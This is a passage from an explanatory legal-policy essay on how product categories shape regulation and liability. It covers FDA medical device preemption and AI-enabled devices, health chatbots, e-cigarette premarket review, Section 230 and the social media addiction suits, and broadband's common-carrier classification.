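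Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had known about hundreds of lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield. She argued that if Congress had meant to stop such suits, someone would surely have said so. She also pointed out that the law gave patients no other way to get compensation, and that the FDA had regarded approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection before it changed its position by the time of *Riegel*.

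Ginsburg has the better account of what Congress wanted in 1976, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority on the outcome, largely agreed with it. But Stevens thought the word "requirement" covered liability rules anyway, and said the clause covered more than Congress had envisioned. Congress divided devices by how much review they needed, and decades later the same division determined who could sue. Nobody seems to have planned this, though it is the clearest link between an early category and a later liability rule.

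The resulting rule has some logic, since makers whose devices were reviewed less closely before sale are more exposed to lawsuits afterward. It also let people with an ASR XL hip sue, and in 2013 DePuy's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims. If the FDA had fully approved the same hip, most of those claims would probably have failed. The rule is hardest on patients whose approved device turns out to be defective even though its maker met every federal requirement. Congress could change this by amending the clause, but bills to do so in 2008 and 2009 did not pass.

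### AI-enabled devices

Most medical devices that use AI are programs that analyze scans or other measurements. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and the FDA had cleared more than 95 percent of those through the 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an older one.

Equivalence is harder to judge for AI software. Two programs that look for signs of stroke in a brain scan have the same intended use, but if their makers trained them on different patients, one may miss strokes that the other detects. The FDA can, and often does, ask for test results, but how well those results predict performance in real hospitals depends on which patients' scans the maker used in the tests.

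Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices and found that 60 of them, about 6 percent, had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. A software recall may involve only a downloadable correction, so the number of recalls doesn't measure injuries. But more testing before sale might have found the faults that appeared so soon afterward.

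AI devices have one advantage over metal hips, because their chains of predicates can start with a device that was evaluated. The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use a route called de novo review, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective. The device can then serve as a predicate. On November 30, 2026, the FDA formally placed two such types of software in Class II, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, and the other analyzes images from a swallowed camera. Both classifications had applied since December 2023.

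The orders also set special controls for each type of device. For the camera software, these address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. *Lohr* allowed state lawsuits to proceed because the federal rules in that case were general, whereas each set of special controls applies to one kind of device. A maker could therefore argue that these controls preempt a state claim that would impose different requirements, even though its product never went through full approval.

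### Intended use and health chatbots

By statute, software is a medical device only if it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers the maker's intention mainly from its labels, advertising and other statements. A 2016 law excluded from the definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

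Suppose two companies build apps on the same language model. One advertises its app as a treatment for depression, and the other calls its app a friend who is always there to listen. A depressed person might have the same conversation with either, but the first app is a medical device, and its maker needs the FDA's permission or an exemption, while the second can go on sale immediately. General chatbots can also go on sale immediately, even though many people use them for emotional support or something close to therapy.

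Relying on the maker's intention is sensible because people use kitchen scales to manage diabetes and novels to get through grief, and the FDA can't review everything that affects someone's health. The test works less well for a chatbot, which can respond to a description of symptoms with advice about that person's condition even if it carries a disclaimer that it is not for medical use. The test also gives companies a reason to avoid making health claims, since a company that studies whether its chatbot relieves depression and advertises the result takes on obligations that a company making no claims avoids.

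The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had not authorized any at the time. The meeting concerned products that makers intend as treatment, so it could inform the FDA's standards for therapy chatbots without making general chatbots subject to those standards.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure can now count as wellness products if their makers offer them only for wellness use. The FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements against certain programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. Both changes reduce the number of products the FDA has to review and make its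 oversight depend more on how makers describe their products.

### Testing competence instead of similarity

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. One idea is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians must, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Under the paper's approach, the FDA would rank devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, so a program that drafts an explanation for a patient would rank below one that can order treatment.

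Asking what a device can do is better than asking whether it resembles an earlier one. The FDA could keep the 510(k) and ask for competence tests as part of the comparison, or make them a special control for a new Class II type. How well this works would depend on the tests, since a program can pass an examination and still fail with patients who describe their symptoms vaguely or leave out something important.

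The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part ranking but asked the agency not to call tools "devices" if they fall outside the statutory definition. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are concerned about the FDA's authority over products that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, so a test modeled on medical competence could leave two regulators responsible for the same product.

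Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a new category, with its own rules, for AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves, so that it is neither regulated like a commercial device nor left unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). The FDA has included AI in its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

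A competence test would apply only to products that are already devices. A demanding test would give the maker of a general chatbot another reason to avoid medical claims, and people could keep using the chatbot for therapy even though no one had tested it for that. The preemption clause covers only devices, so it would not protect that company from lawsuits, and people have begun to sue chatbot makers under ordinary state law.

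## Cigarettes and e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapor that the user inhales. It burns nothing and contains no tobacco leaf, although the nicotine usually comes from tobacco plants. E-cigarettes went on sale in the United States in 2007. The FDA first treated them as unapproved medical products, and importers sued to have them placed in the same category as cigarettes.

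### The label the importers wanted

In April 2009 the FDA refused entry to a shipment from the importer NJOY (legally named Sottera) because its e-cigarettes appeared to be unapproved combinations of a drug and a device. Another importer, Smoking Everywhere, sued that month, and NJOY joined the case. The FDA's classification would have required makers to prove their products safe and effective before selling them. A lawyer's blog post, *Court held that FDA can only regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco products* (2010), explains that makers would have needed to run expensive clinical trials of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking.

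The rules for tobacco products were much lighter than those for drugs because of an earlier dispute over cigarettes. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes on the ground that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The FDA had documented that cigarettes are unsafe, so it would have had to ban them if they were regulated as drugs, but Congress had passed six tobacco laws that assumed they would stay on sale.

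When the importers sued, the FDA had no authority over tobacco products sold without medical claims. Two months later, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA power over products "made or derived from tobacco".

The D.C. Circuit's *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010) put e-cigarettes under the 2009 Tobacco Control Act unless their makers sell them for therapeutic purposes. NJOY said it sold its product for "smoking pleasure", and the FDA did not appear to dispute this. Two of the three judges read the Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* as covering every tobacco product sold without medical claims. Judge Merrick Garland thought that decision covered only products that contain tobacco, since the FDA had already approved nicotine gum and patches and would not have had to ban e-cigarettes. But he reached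 the same result because the 2009 act also included products "derived from" tobacco.

The FDA argued that losing the case would hamper any effort to make e-cigarettes healthier. The majority answered that the act let the agency regulate sales, advertising and manufacturing and set product standards. The majority did not mention the act's premarket review, which later became the heaviest burden on the industry.

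### The cut-off date

A tobacco product that was on the American market on February 15, 2007, can stay on sale without review. Members of Congress introduced an earlier version of the Tobacco Control Act on that day. Any product that came later, or that its maker has modified since then, counts as "new" and needs the FDA's permission.

The maker of a new product can get permission by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one from before the cut-off, or to one the FDA has already found equivalent, much as with medical devices. If the maker has only made a minor change to an additive, it can ask for an exemption from that comparison. Otherwise it must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that existing tobacco users will stop against the chance that people who use nothing will start.

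Marlboro, Camel and other leading cigarette brands were decades old by 2007, but e-cigarettes had barely arrived. Almost none met the 2007 cutoff date, so new e-cigarettes had no older product to be compared with. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, the agency received no equivalence reports for e-cigarettes. It authorized two cigarettes by comparison with older products and 45 through exemptions. Approval through these routes is not automatic, since the agency also denied 652 exemption requests for cigarettes that year.

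At first the date did not affect e-cigarettes, because the act automatically covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and left the FDA to add other products by regulation. The agency added e-cigarettes in 2016, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) recounts in a ruling on vape maker VDX Distro. It then held off enforcing the premarket review requirement against products already on sale, and eventually set a deadline of September 2020 for applications. The importers' victory had given the industry almost ten years without premarket review.

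### Twenty-six million applications

The FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* gives yearly counts of applications under the public-health standard. For e-cigarettes, they add up as follows from October 2019 through September 2025:

| Outcome | E-cigarette applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 26.6 million |
| Refused before scientific review | 24.9 million |
| Denied | 1.49 million |
| Authorized | 39 |

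The total is large because each product needs its own application, and one company's submission covered more than 17 million products. The FDA turned away about 94 percent of the applications before reviewing their science, so comparing the 39 it granted with the 26.6 million it received exaggerates how strict the scientific review was. Still, the agency denied about 38,000 applications for each one it granted. Another 145,566 were pending at the end of September 2025.

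The FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products by May 2026, according to the Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*. In August it also authorized an updated Juul device with an age-verification system, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026), in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, compared the list of authorized products with checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets and other shops. Unauthorized products made up 69.4 percent of spending on e-cigarettes and 97.6 percent of spending on disposable ones. The true share may well be higher because the data leave out vape shops and online sales, although the study may also have counted some authorized products as unauthorized because their makers had changed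 the label.

The FDA rarely punishes shops for these sales, so the law is much stricter as written than as enforced, as it is with unapproved drugs. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency inspected about 119,000 tobacco retailers, but it sent physical stores only about 120 warning letters over unauthorized products and sought fines against 20.

The FDA's funding makes this harder to fix. Fees on cigarettes, cigars and other older products pay for all of its tobacco work, while e-cigarette companies pay no fees. Congress has set the total at $712 million a year, so the agency got no extra money from e-cigarette makers when the applications arrived.

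### Smokers who switch and teenagers who start

Smoking and secondhand smoke kill an estimated 490,000 Americans a year, and most of the danger comes from burning tobacco. In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes take in less of many toxic substances. When the FDA (2026) authorized four new products in May, it described e-cigarettes as less harmful alternatives for the more than 25 million Americans who still smoke.

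E-cigarettes can also help people quit smoking. In a British trial published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues gave 886 smokers counseling and either an e-cigarette or nicotine-replacement products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the other group. But 80 percent of those who had quit with e-cigarettes were still using them. The size of the long-term benefit is uncertain because e-cigarettes are too new for anyone to have measured the effects of forty years of use.

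Teenage use counts against e-cigarettes. In 2019, the peak year, 27.5 percent of American high-school students said in a federal survey that they currently used them. Schoute and colleagues cite surveys that put the 2024 rate at 7.8 percent among high-school students, 3.5 percent among middle-school students and 14.8 percent among adults aged 18 to 24. By May 2026 teen vaping was at a ten-year low, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The FDA attributes much of the appeal to flavors. When it cracked down on sweet-flavored cartridges, many young people switched to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavors.

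Suppose that vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking. A smoker who switches completely then avoids nine-tenths of the harm, enough to offset nine teenagers who take up vaping and would otherwise have used nothing. If one in ten of those teenagers goes on to smoke because of it, the switch offsets fewer than five. If vaping does half the harm of smoking and none of the teenagers go on to smoke, the switch offsets only one. The real numbers are in dispute, but a chemical analysis of the vapor can't show whether e-cigarettes reduce total harm without evidence about who will use them. This is a strong argument for reviewing e-cigarettes before sale, even if they are much safer than cigarettes.

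A cigarette that was on sale in February 2007 never has to pass the public-health test, and it is hard to see how one could. The reasons for testing e-cigarettes do not justify that exemption. Clive Bates, a consultant who favors lighter rules for vaping, complained in Tobacco Reporter that thousands of burned tobacco products remain on the market while the FDA has authorized only a few e-cigarettes. He also blamed the high burden of proof for the growth of the illicit market. Weak enforcement deserves at least as much of the blame, but whatever the cause, many smokers who switch are buying e-cigarettes that the FDA has not authorized.

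Only Congress can change the 2007 date. The FDA could still narrow the regulatory gap by tightening the rules on cigarettes, since the act lets it set product standards for them too.

### Flavors in court

The FDA refused to authorize most flavored e-cigarettes because their makers had not shown that the flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavor did. It looked for a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or other equally reliable evidence. Its earlier guidance had suggested that new long-term studies would probably be unnecessary. Two makers of sweet-flavored liquids persuaded the Fifth Circuit that the agency had unfairly changed its position.

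In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court held 9 to 0 that the lower court was wrong to set the denials aside as arbitrary (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*). It sent back the narrower question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. Justice Samuel Alito also wrote that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). A company that builds a business while an agency is not enforcing the law therefore gets little protection when enforcement starts.

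The Court did not decide whether the FDA should have invited public comment before adopting its standard for flavors. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that it should have, and threw out another group of denials. The FDA can adopt the standard again if it follows the proper procedure.

By then the agency had already loosened its approach. On May 5 it authorized mango and blueberry e-cigarettes from Glas, the first in any flavor but tobacco or menthol. Users have to verify their age with a government ID, and the device stops working when it is away from their phone. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas products in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely, but that the fruit flavors did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor. The FDA reasoned that Glas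 did not have to show an added benefit for adults because young people were unlikely to use a locked device. This is sensible if the lock works outside a study, and the agency has required Glas to report on that.

Three days later the FDA issued guidance that lets companies sell some products before it has fully reviewed them. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulatory Reset* (2026), a product qualifies only if its application has passed the agency's initial checks. The FDA did not invite public comment on this policy either. Some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of it the night before, two of them told the Associated Press (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained about the FDA's commissioner for months before the guidance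 came out. Those complaints are some evidence of industry influence, but they don't show who asked for the policy.

The policy is now being challenged in court, and the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored liquids, has asked to help defend it, arguing that a reversal could force its products off the shelves (Law360, *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). The company already depended on an exemption that was only months old. In late September the FDA announced that it would reconsider its whole approach to these applications.

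### What NJOY won

In March 2023 Altria, which makes Marlboro, bought NJOY for $2.75 billion. It agreed to pay another $250 million if the FDA authorized a particular menthol pod, according to Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes*. The FDA authorized the pod in June 2024. Strict review can thus be very valuable to a company that passes it, especially if the FDA keeps unauthorized competitors out.

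Even so, NJOY is back in court against the FDA. In September 2026 it joined another Altria subsidiary and several Texas plaintiffs in suing over slow reviews (Reason, *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine*, 2026). The act gives the agency at most 180 days to decide an application, and the companies say the FDA has not met that deadline. In the complaint, Altria (2026) notes that it asked for a less burdensome application process in 2019.

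The tobacco label may still have been the right choice for NJOY. The drug label would have kept its products off the market until it finished its trials, and possibly for good. But the tobacco category carried almost no FDA rules when the importers sued for it, and Congress added rules before they won. Under those rules, NJOY has to account for its products' effects on the teenagers they might attract as well as on the smokers who buy them, while Altria can keep selling the Marlboros that were on the market in 2007 without accounting for either.

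## Online platforms and broadband

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left courts with two classification problems that lasted for decades. One part, Section 230, limits an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post. Another part determines whether a company that sells internet access is a common carrier, a business such as a telephone company that has to serve the public on fair terms. An appeals court read Section 230 broadly in 1997, and that reading has mostly held. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband in 2002, then reversed itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024. A court settled on the 2002 classification in 2025.

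### Publisher or distributor

In American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a false statement as if it had written the statement. A distributor such as a bookstore is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor. CompuServe won the case because an outside firm wrote the newsletter in question and CompuServe did not review it.

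Prodigy, a competing service, presented itself as family-friendly and removed offensive posts. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York state judge ruled in 1995 that this control over content made Prodigy a publisher. Under the two rulings, a service faced less legal risk if it did not moderate its message boards.

Congress passed Section 230 largely to reverse the Prodigy decision. Its key sentence, which Trial Magazine quotes, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The sentence doesn't mention distributors, so a court could have read it as leaving the bookstore rule in place. (It also protects only other people's words, which makes it a less obvious defense for a company whose chatbot writes its own.)

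In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 bars distributor liability as well as publisher liability. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about it and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran got threatening calls, at one point about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement, but others followed. Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, and that it was liable because he had notified it of the posts. The court rejected this argument because it considered distributor liability a form of publisher liability.

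The court worried that if a complaint made services liable, they would delete posts without checking whether the complaint was true. Suppose a post earns a service one cent, and ignoring a complaint about it carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 judgment. The expected cost of ignoring the complaint is $5, 500 times what the post earns, so the service would delete the post.

This is a good argument against liability on notice, but accepting it left Zeran with no one to sue except a poster he couldn't identify. A notice rule was also workable. Congress adopted one for copyright in 1998. Services generally keep their protection under that rule if they remove material after a valid complaint. The system produces some wrongful removals, but services that host users' posts have grown enormously under it.

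Other courts followed *Zeran*, including the California Supreme Court in 2006, despite its misgivings about the result. They also applied Section 230 well beyond defamation. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a mother couldn't sue a site for recommending a message board to her son, who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 but kept the general rule. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided a case about recommendations without ruling on Section 230.

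### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs made more progress by arguing that *Zeran* didn't cover their claims than by asking courts to overrule it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men killed in a car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The car had been going more than 100 miles per hour, and a passenger had opened the filter. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Snap could have removed its own filter without changing anything its users posted.

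A much larger set of cases tested how far this reasoning went. Hundreds of young people and their families sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the apps were addictive. The companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred all of the claims, while the plaintiffs argued that neither barred any of them. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both positions in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) and considered the apps' features one at a time. She mainly asked whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published other people's content.

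| Alleged design defect | Could the claim proceed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Yes | A company could alert parents without changing what it publishes |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Yes | Users would decide to see less |
| Filters that alter a user's face | Yes | The picture can do harm before anyone posts it |
| No default time limits or nighttime blocks | No | Section 230: the company would have to publish less |
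| Endless feeds and autoplay | No | Section 230: same reason |
| Algorithms that choose posts to hold attention | No | Section 230: choosing what to show is publishing |
| Timing of notifications about a company's own awards | No | First Amendment: the notifications are the company's speech |

The plaintiffs argued that the algorithms were different because their purpose was to keep children watching, whatever the content. Gonzalez Rogers replied that, under that reasoning, any website that makes money by holding readers' interest would lose its protection. But she allowed the failure-to-warn claims to proceed for all the features, because a warning doesn't change what users post. A company could therefore be liable for not warning children about an endless feed, even though a design claim couldn't force it to end the feed.

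This approach follows the text of Section 230 and gives companies a usable test, but some of its distinctions are very fine. For example, it treats a time limit that a teenager can switch on differently from the same limit switched on by default.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Similar suits in California's state courts went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. In October 2023 she ruled that social media platforms are not products, so the plaintiffs could not sue under product liability law, but she let them sue for ordinary negligence. Techdirt quotes her three reasons for rejecting the product liability claims. First, the platforms are neither tangible nor analogous to tangible goods. Second, courts judge a design partly by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is hard when nobody can easily define what the platform has to do. Third, the companies' dealings with users are better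 understood as a course of conduct carried out through algorithms.

The first of these cases to reach a jury involved a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube and Instagram heavily since childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). So the state jury heard infinite scroll and autoplay described as careless design, although the federal judge had ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over both.

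On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as the first time a jury had found that such apps should be treated as defective products. On the YouTube *Verdict Form* (2026) from the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the jury found that the company was negligent in designing or operating the platform, that a reasonable platform designer would have warned users, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. But the form has no question about whether YouTube is a product or has a defect. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

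K.G.M. won even though the court did not treat the platforms as products. Her lawyers had to prove carelessness, and they had unusually good evidence, including an internal Meta document about recruiting children as "tweens" in order to "win big with teens." Strict product liability would matter more to a plaintiff without such evidence.

Separating design from content is the harder problem. K.G.M. testified that she used beauty filters and constantly compared herself with other people on the apps. Filters are part of the company's design, but the people she compared herself with were other users, whose posts the jury was supposed to ignore. An endless feed probably hooks people only if its content interests them. The companies also pointed to records of abuse at home and said that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence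 was a substantial factor, not the sole cause. One verdict also can't show how much harm these features do to teenagers in general.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, finding ample evidence for it and ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies (MLex, 2026, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). Meta contends that the plaintiffs' theory improperly gets around Section 230. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, disagreed "vigorously" with both 2023 rulings and wondered whether they would survive appeal (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*). About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending when the jury ruled, so the appeals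 could matter far more than the $6 million.

Courts also disagree about whether an app can be a product. Gonzalez Rogers declined to call whole platforms products but held that some of their features could be, because people use them much as they use physical goods. In a case over fentanyl sales on Snapchat, another Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let product claims proceed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which describes these rulings, argues that California should extend product liability to platform features. Courts created the doctrine because mass production had separated makers from buyers, and a company that gives the same software to billions of strangers resembles a manufacturer more than a doctor or a lawyer. Kuhl thought applying product liability to platforms was like trying to "fit a four-dimensional peg into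 a three-dimensional hole" and that negligence law was flexible enough. The case for extending product liability is stronger for a beauty filter, which works the same way for everyone, than for a feed, whose effect depends on the content it shows.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In 2023, the attorneys general of 29 states sued Meta in federal court under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, which did not require them to show that Instagram was a product. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to keep children using them, misled the public about the apps' safety and collected data on children under 13. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety.

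The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers, and Meta settled eight days later. The deal covers 47 states and is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. That averages less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The judge approved the deal the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Under the settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta also has to hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, offer a feed that isn't personalized and pay for an independent auditor (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*). Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that private plaintiffs could not use design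 claims to demand changes such as default time limits and nighttime blocks. A company can agree to terms that Section 230 would prevent a court from imposing, and the prospect of a long trial gave Meta a reason to do so.

The settlement doesn't bind Meta's competitors, but it puts pressure on them. Meta will pay about 30 percent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. If they adopt the protections, Meta's daily limit will drop to one hour. Meta (2026) justified its call for them to follow by noting that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. That is a fair point about safety, since a limit on Instagram does little for a child who switches to TikTok. Having rivals adopt the protections is also in Meta's commercial interest,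 because it would otherwise lose teenagers' time to them.

### Broadband changes category

The 1996 act defines a "telecommunications service" as one that offers the public, for a fee, transmission of the customer's own information without changing it. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information. Broadband fits both descriptions because it carries whatever data the customer chooses and comes with functions such as looking up website addresses. Classifying it as a telecommunications service makes its providers common carriers, which must charge reasonable rates and can't discriminate unreasonably among customers.

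| FCC decision | Label for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld the label in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, which helped the cable companies. As common carriers, they might have had to open their lines to smaller internet providers, including Brand X, a California company that challenged the decision. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Brand X because it had already held in 2000 that cable broadband included a telecommunications service.

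The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005). *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the majority found the 1996 act ambiguous about what a cable company "offers". The majority also said that an earlier court decision could bind the agency only if the court had found the statute's meaning clear. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia compared the FCC to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes but denies offering delivery.

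The label became a political issue because of net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful websites or charge them for faster delivery. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC couldn't impose its main net neutrality rules on an information service, because they amounted to common-carrier regulation. The next year the agency changed the label so that it could adopt such rules, but it declined to use many of its other powers over common carriers, including rate setting. A new majority changed the label back in 2017, and another restored the 2015 label in April 2024. All three votes were 3 to 2 along party lines.

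In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider an agency's opinion but don't have to defer to it. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright* to broadband and held that internet providers offer an information service because they let customers retrieve information. The groups defending the 2024 order decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

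### What happened to investment

Internet providers warned that common-carrier status would make them invest less in their networks. Simple comparisons of spending before and after the 2015 decision gave conflicting results. The economist Hal Singer calculated that capital spending by twelve large providers fell by 5.6 percent between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, found that spending by publicly traded providers was about 5 percent higher in the two years after the decision than in the two years before. The two calculations covered different companies and periods, and Singer excluded some spending unrelated to American broadband, such as AT&T's in Mexico.

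Neither comparison shows what providers would have spent under the other label. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, tried to estimate this in *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017) by comparing telecommunications with other industries. He concluded that the threat of reclassification had reduced investment by 20 to 30 percent between 2011 and 2015. That result depends on the assumptions that the effect began in 2010, when the FCC first proposed reclassification, and that the other industries show how telecommunications would otherwise have developed. Christopher Hooton's *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020) found no effect on investment from the American rule changes of 2010 and 2015. Hooton had been chief economist of a trade group for internet companies that favored the rules.

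*Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (Briglauer et al., 2022) compared 32 developed countries and estimated that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fiber networks by 22 to 25 percent. This is the best evidence for the providers' position, but it concerns net neutrality rules, not the FCC's classification of broadband as a service like the telephone. A country can have the rules without that classification, which also gives the FCC powers beyond net neutrality.

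The FCC concluded in 2017 that common-carrier status had probably reduced broadband investment, and in 2024 that the evidence was inconclusive. The 2024 conclusion better reflects the American studies. Networks take years to plan, and a provider that expects its status to change again after the next election has little reason to change its budget in response to the current one. The frequent changes may therefore have hidden the effect that a permanent status would have had.

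### Why one reading held and the other didn't

A majority of the FCC's five members could change how broadband was classified, and each new president could appoint a new majority. No agency had comparable power over Section 230. Once the appeals courts had adopted *Zeran*'s reading of the statute, only Congress or the Supreme Court could replace it nationwide.

The treatment of precedent widened this difference. Judges who followed *Zeran* made it harder for the next judge to disagree, but under *Brand X*, a court that upheld one label for broadband as reasonable left the FCC free to choose the other. Without that rule, the Ninth Circuit's 2000 decision might have made cable broadband a telecommunications service throughout the western states, and that label could have lasted instead of the one the FCC chose in 2002.

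Companies had also come to depend much more on *Zeran* than on the broadband label. A service that publishes millions of posts a day without reading them first depends on not being liable for each one. Returning to the bookstore rule would have required only modest changes from AOL in 1997, but today large platforms would have to handle enormous numbers of complaints or delete far more of what people write. This looks like lock-in, but the rule may also have survived because many lawmakers and judges still share the Fourth Circuit's worry about careless deletion. The broadband label was easier to change because the FCC never used its full powers over common carriers, and providers ran much the same networks under either label.

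Now that courts no longer defer to the FCC's reading of the Communications Act, broadband's legal category, like Section 230, depends more on Congress and the courts. A future FCC that wanted to restore common-carrier status would have to persuade another appeals court or the Supreme Court that the Sixth Circuit had misread the act, or wait for Congress to amend it. States have more room to act because the D.C. Circuit in 2019 rejected the FCC's attempt to block all state net neutrality laws, and California has such a law.

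## Chatbots in court: product, service or speech

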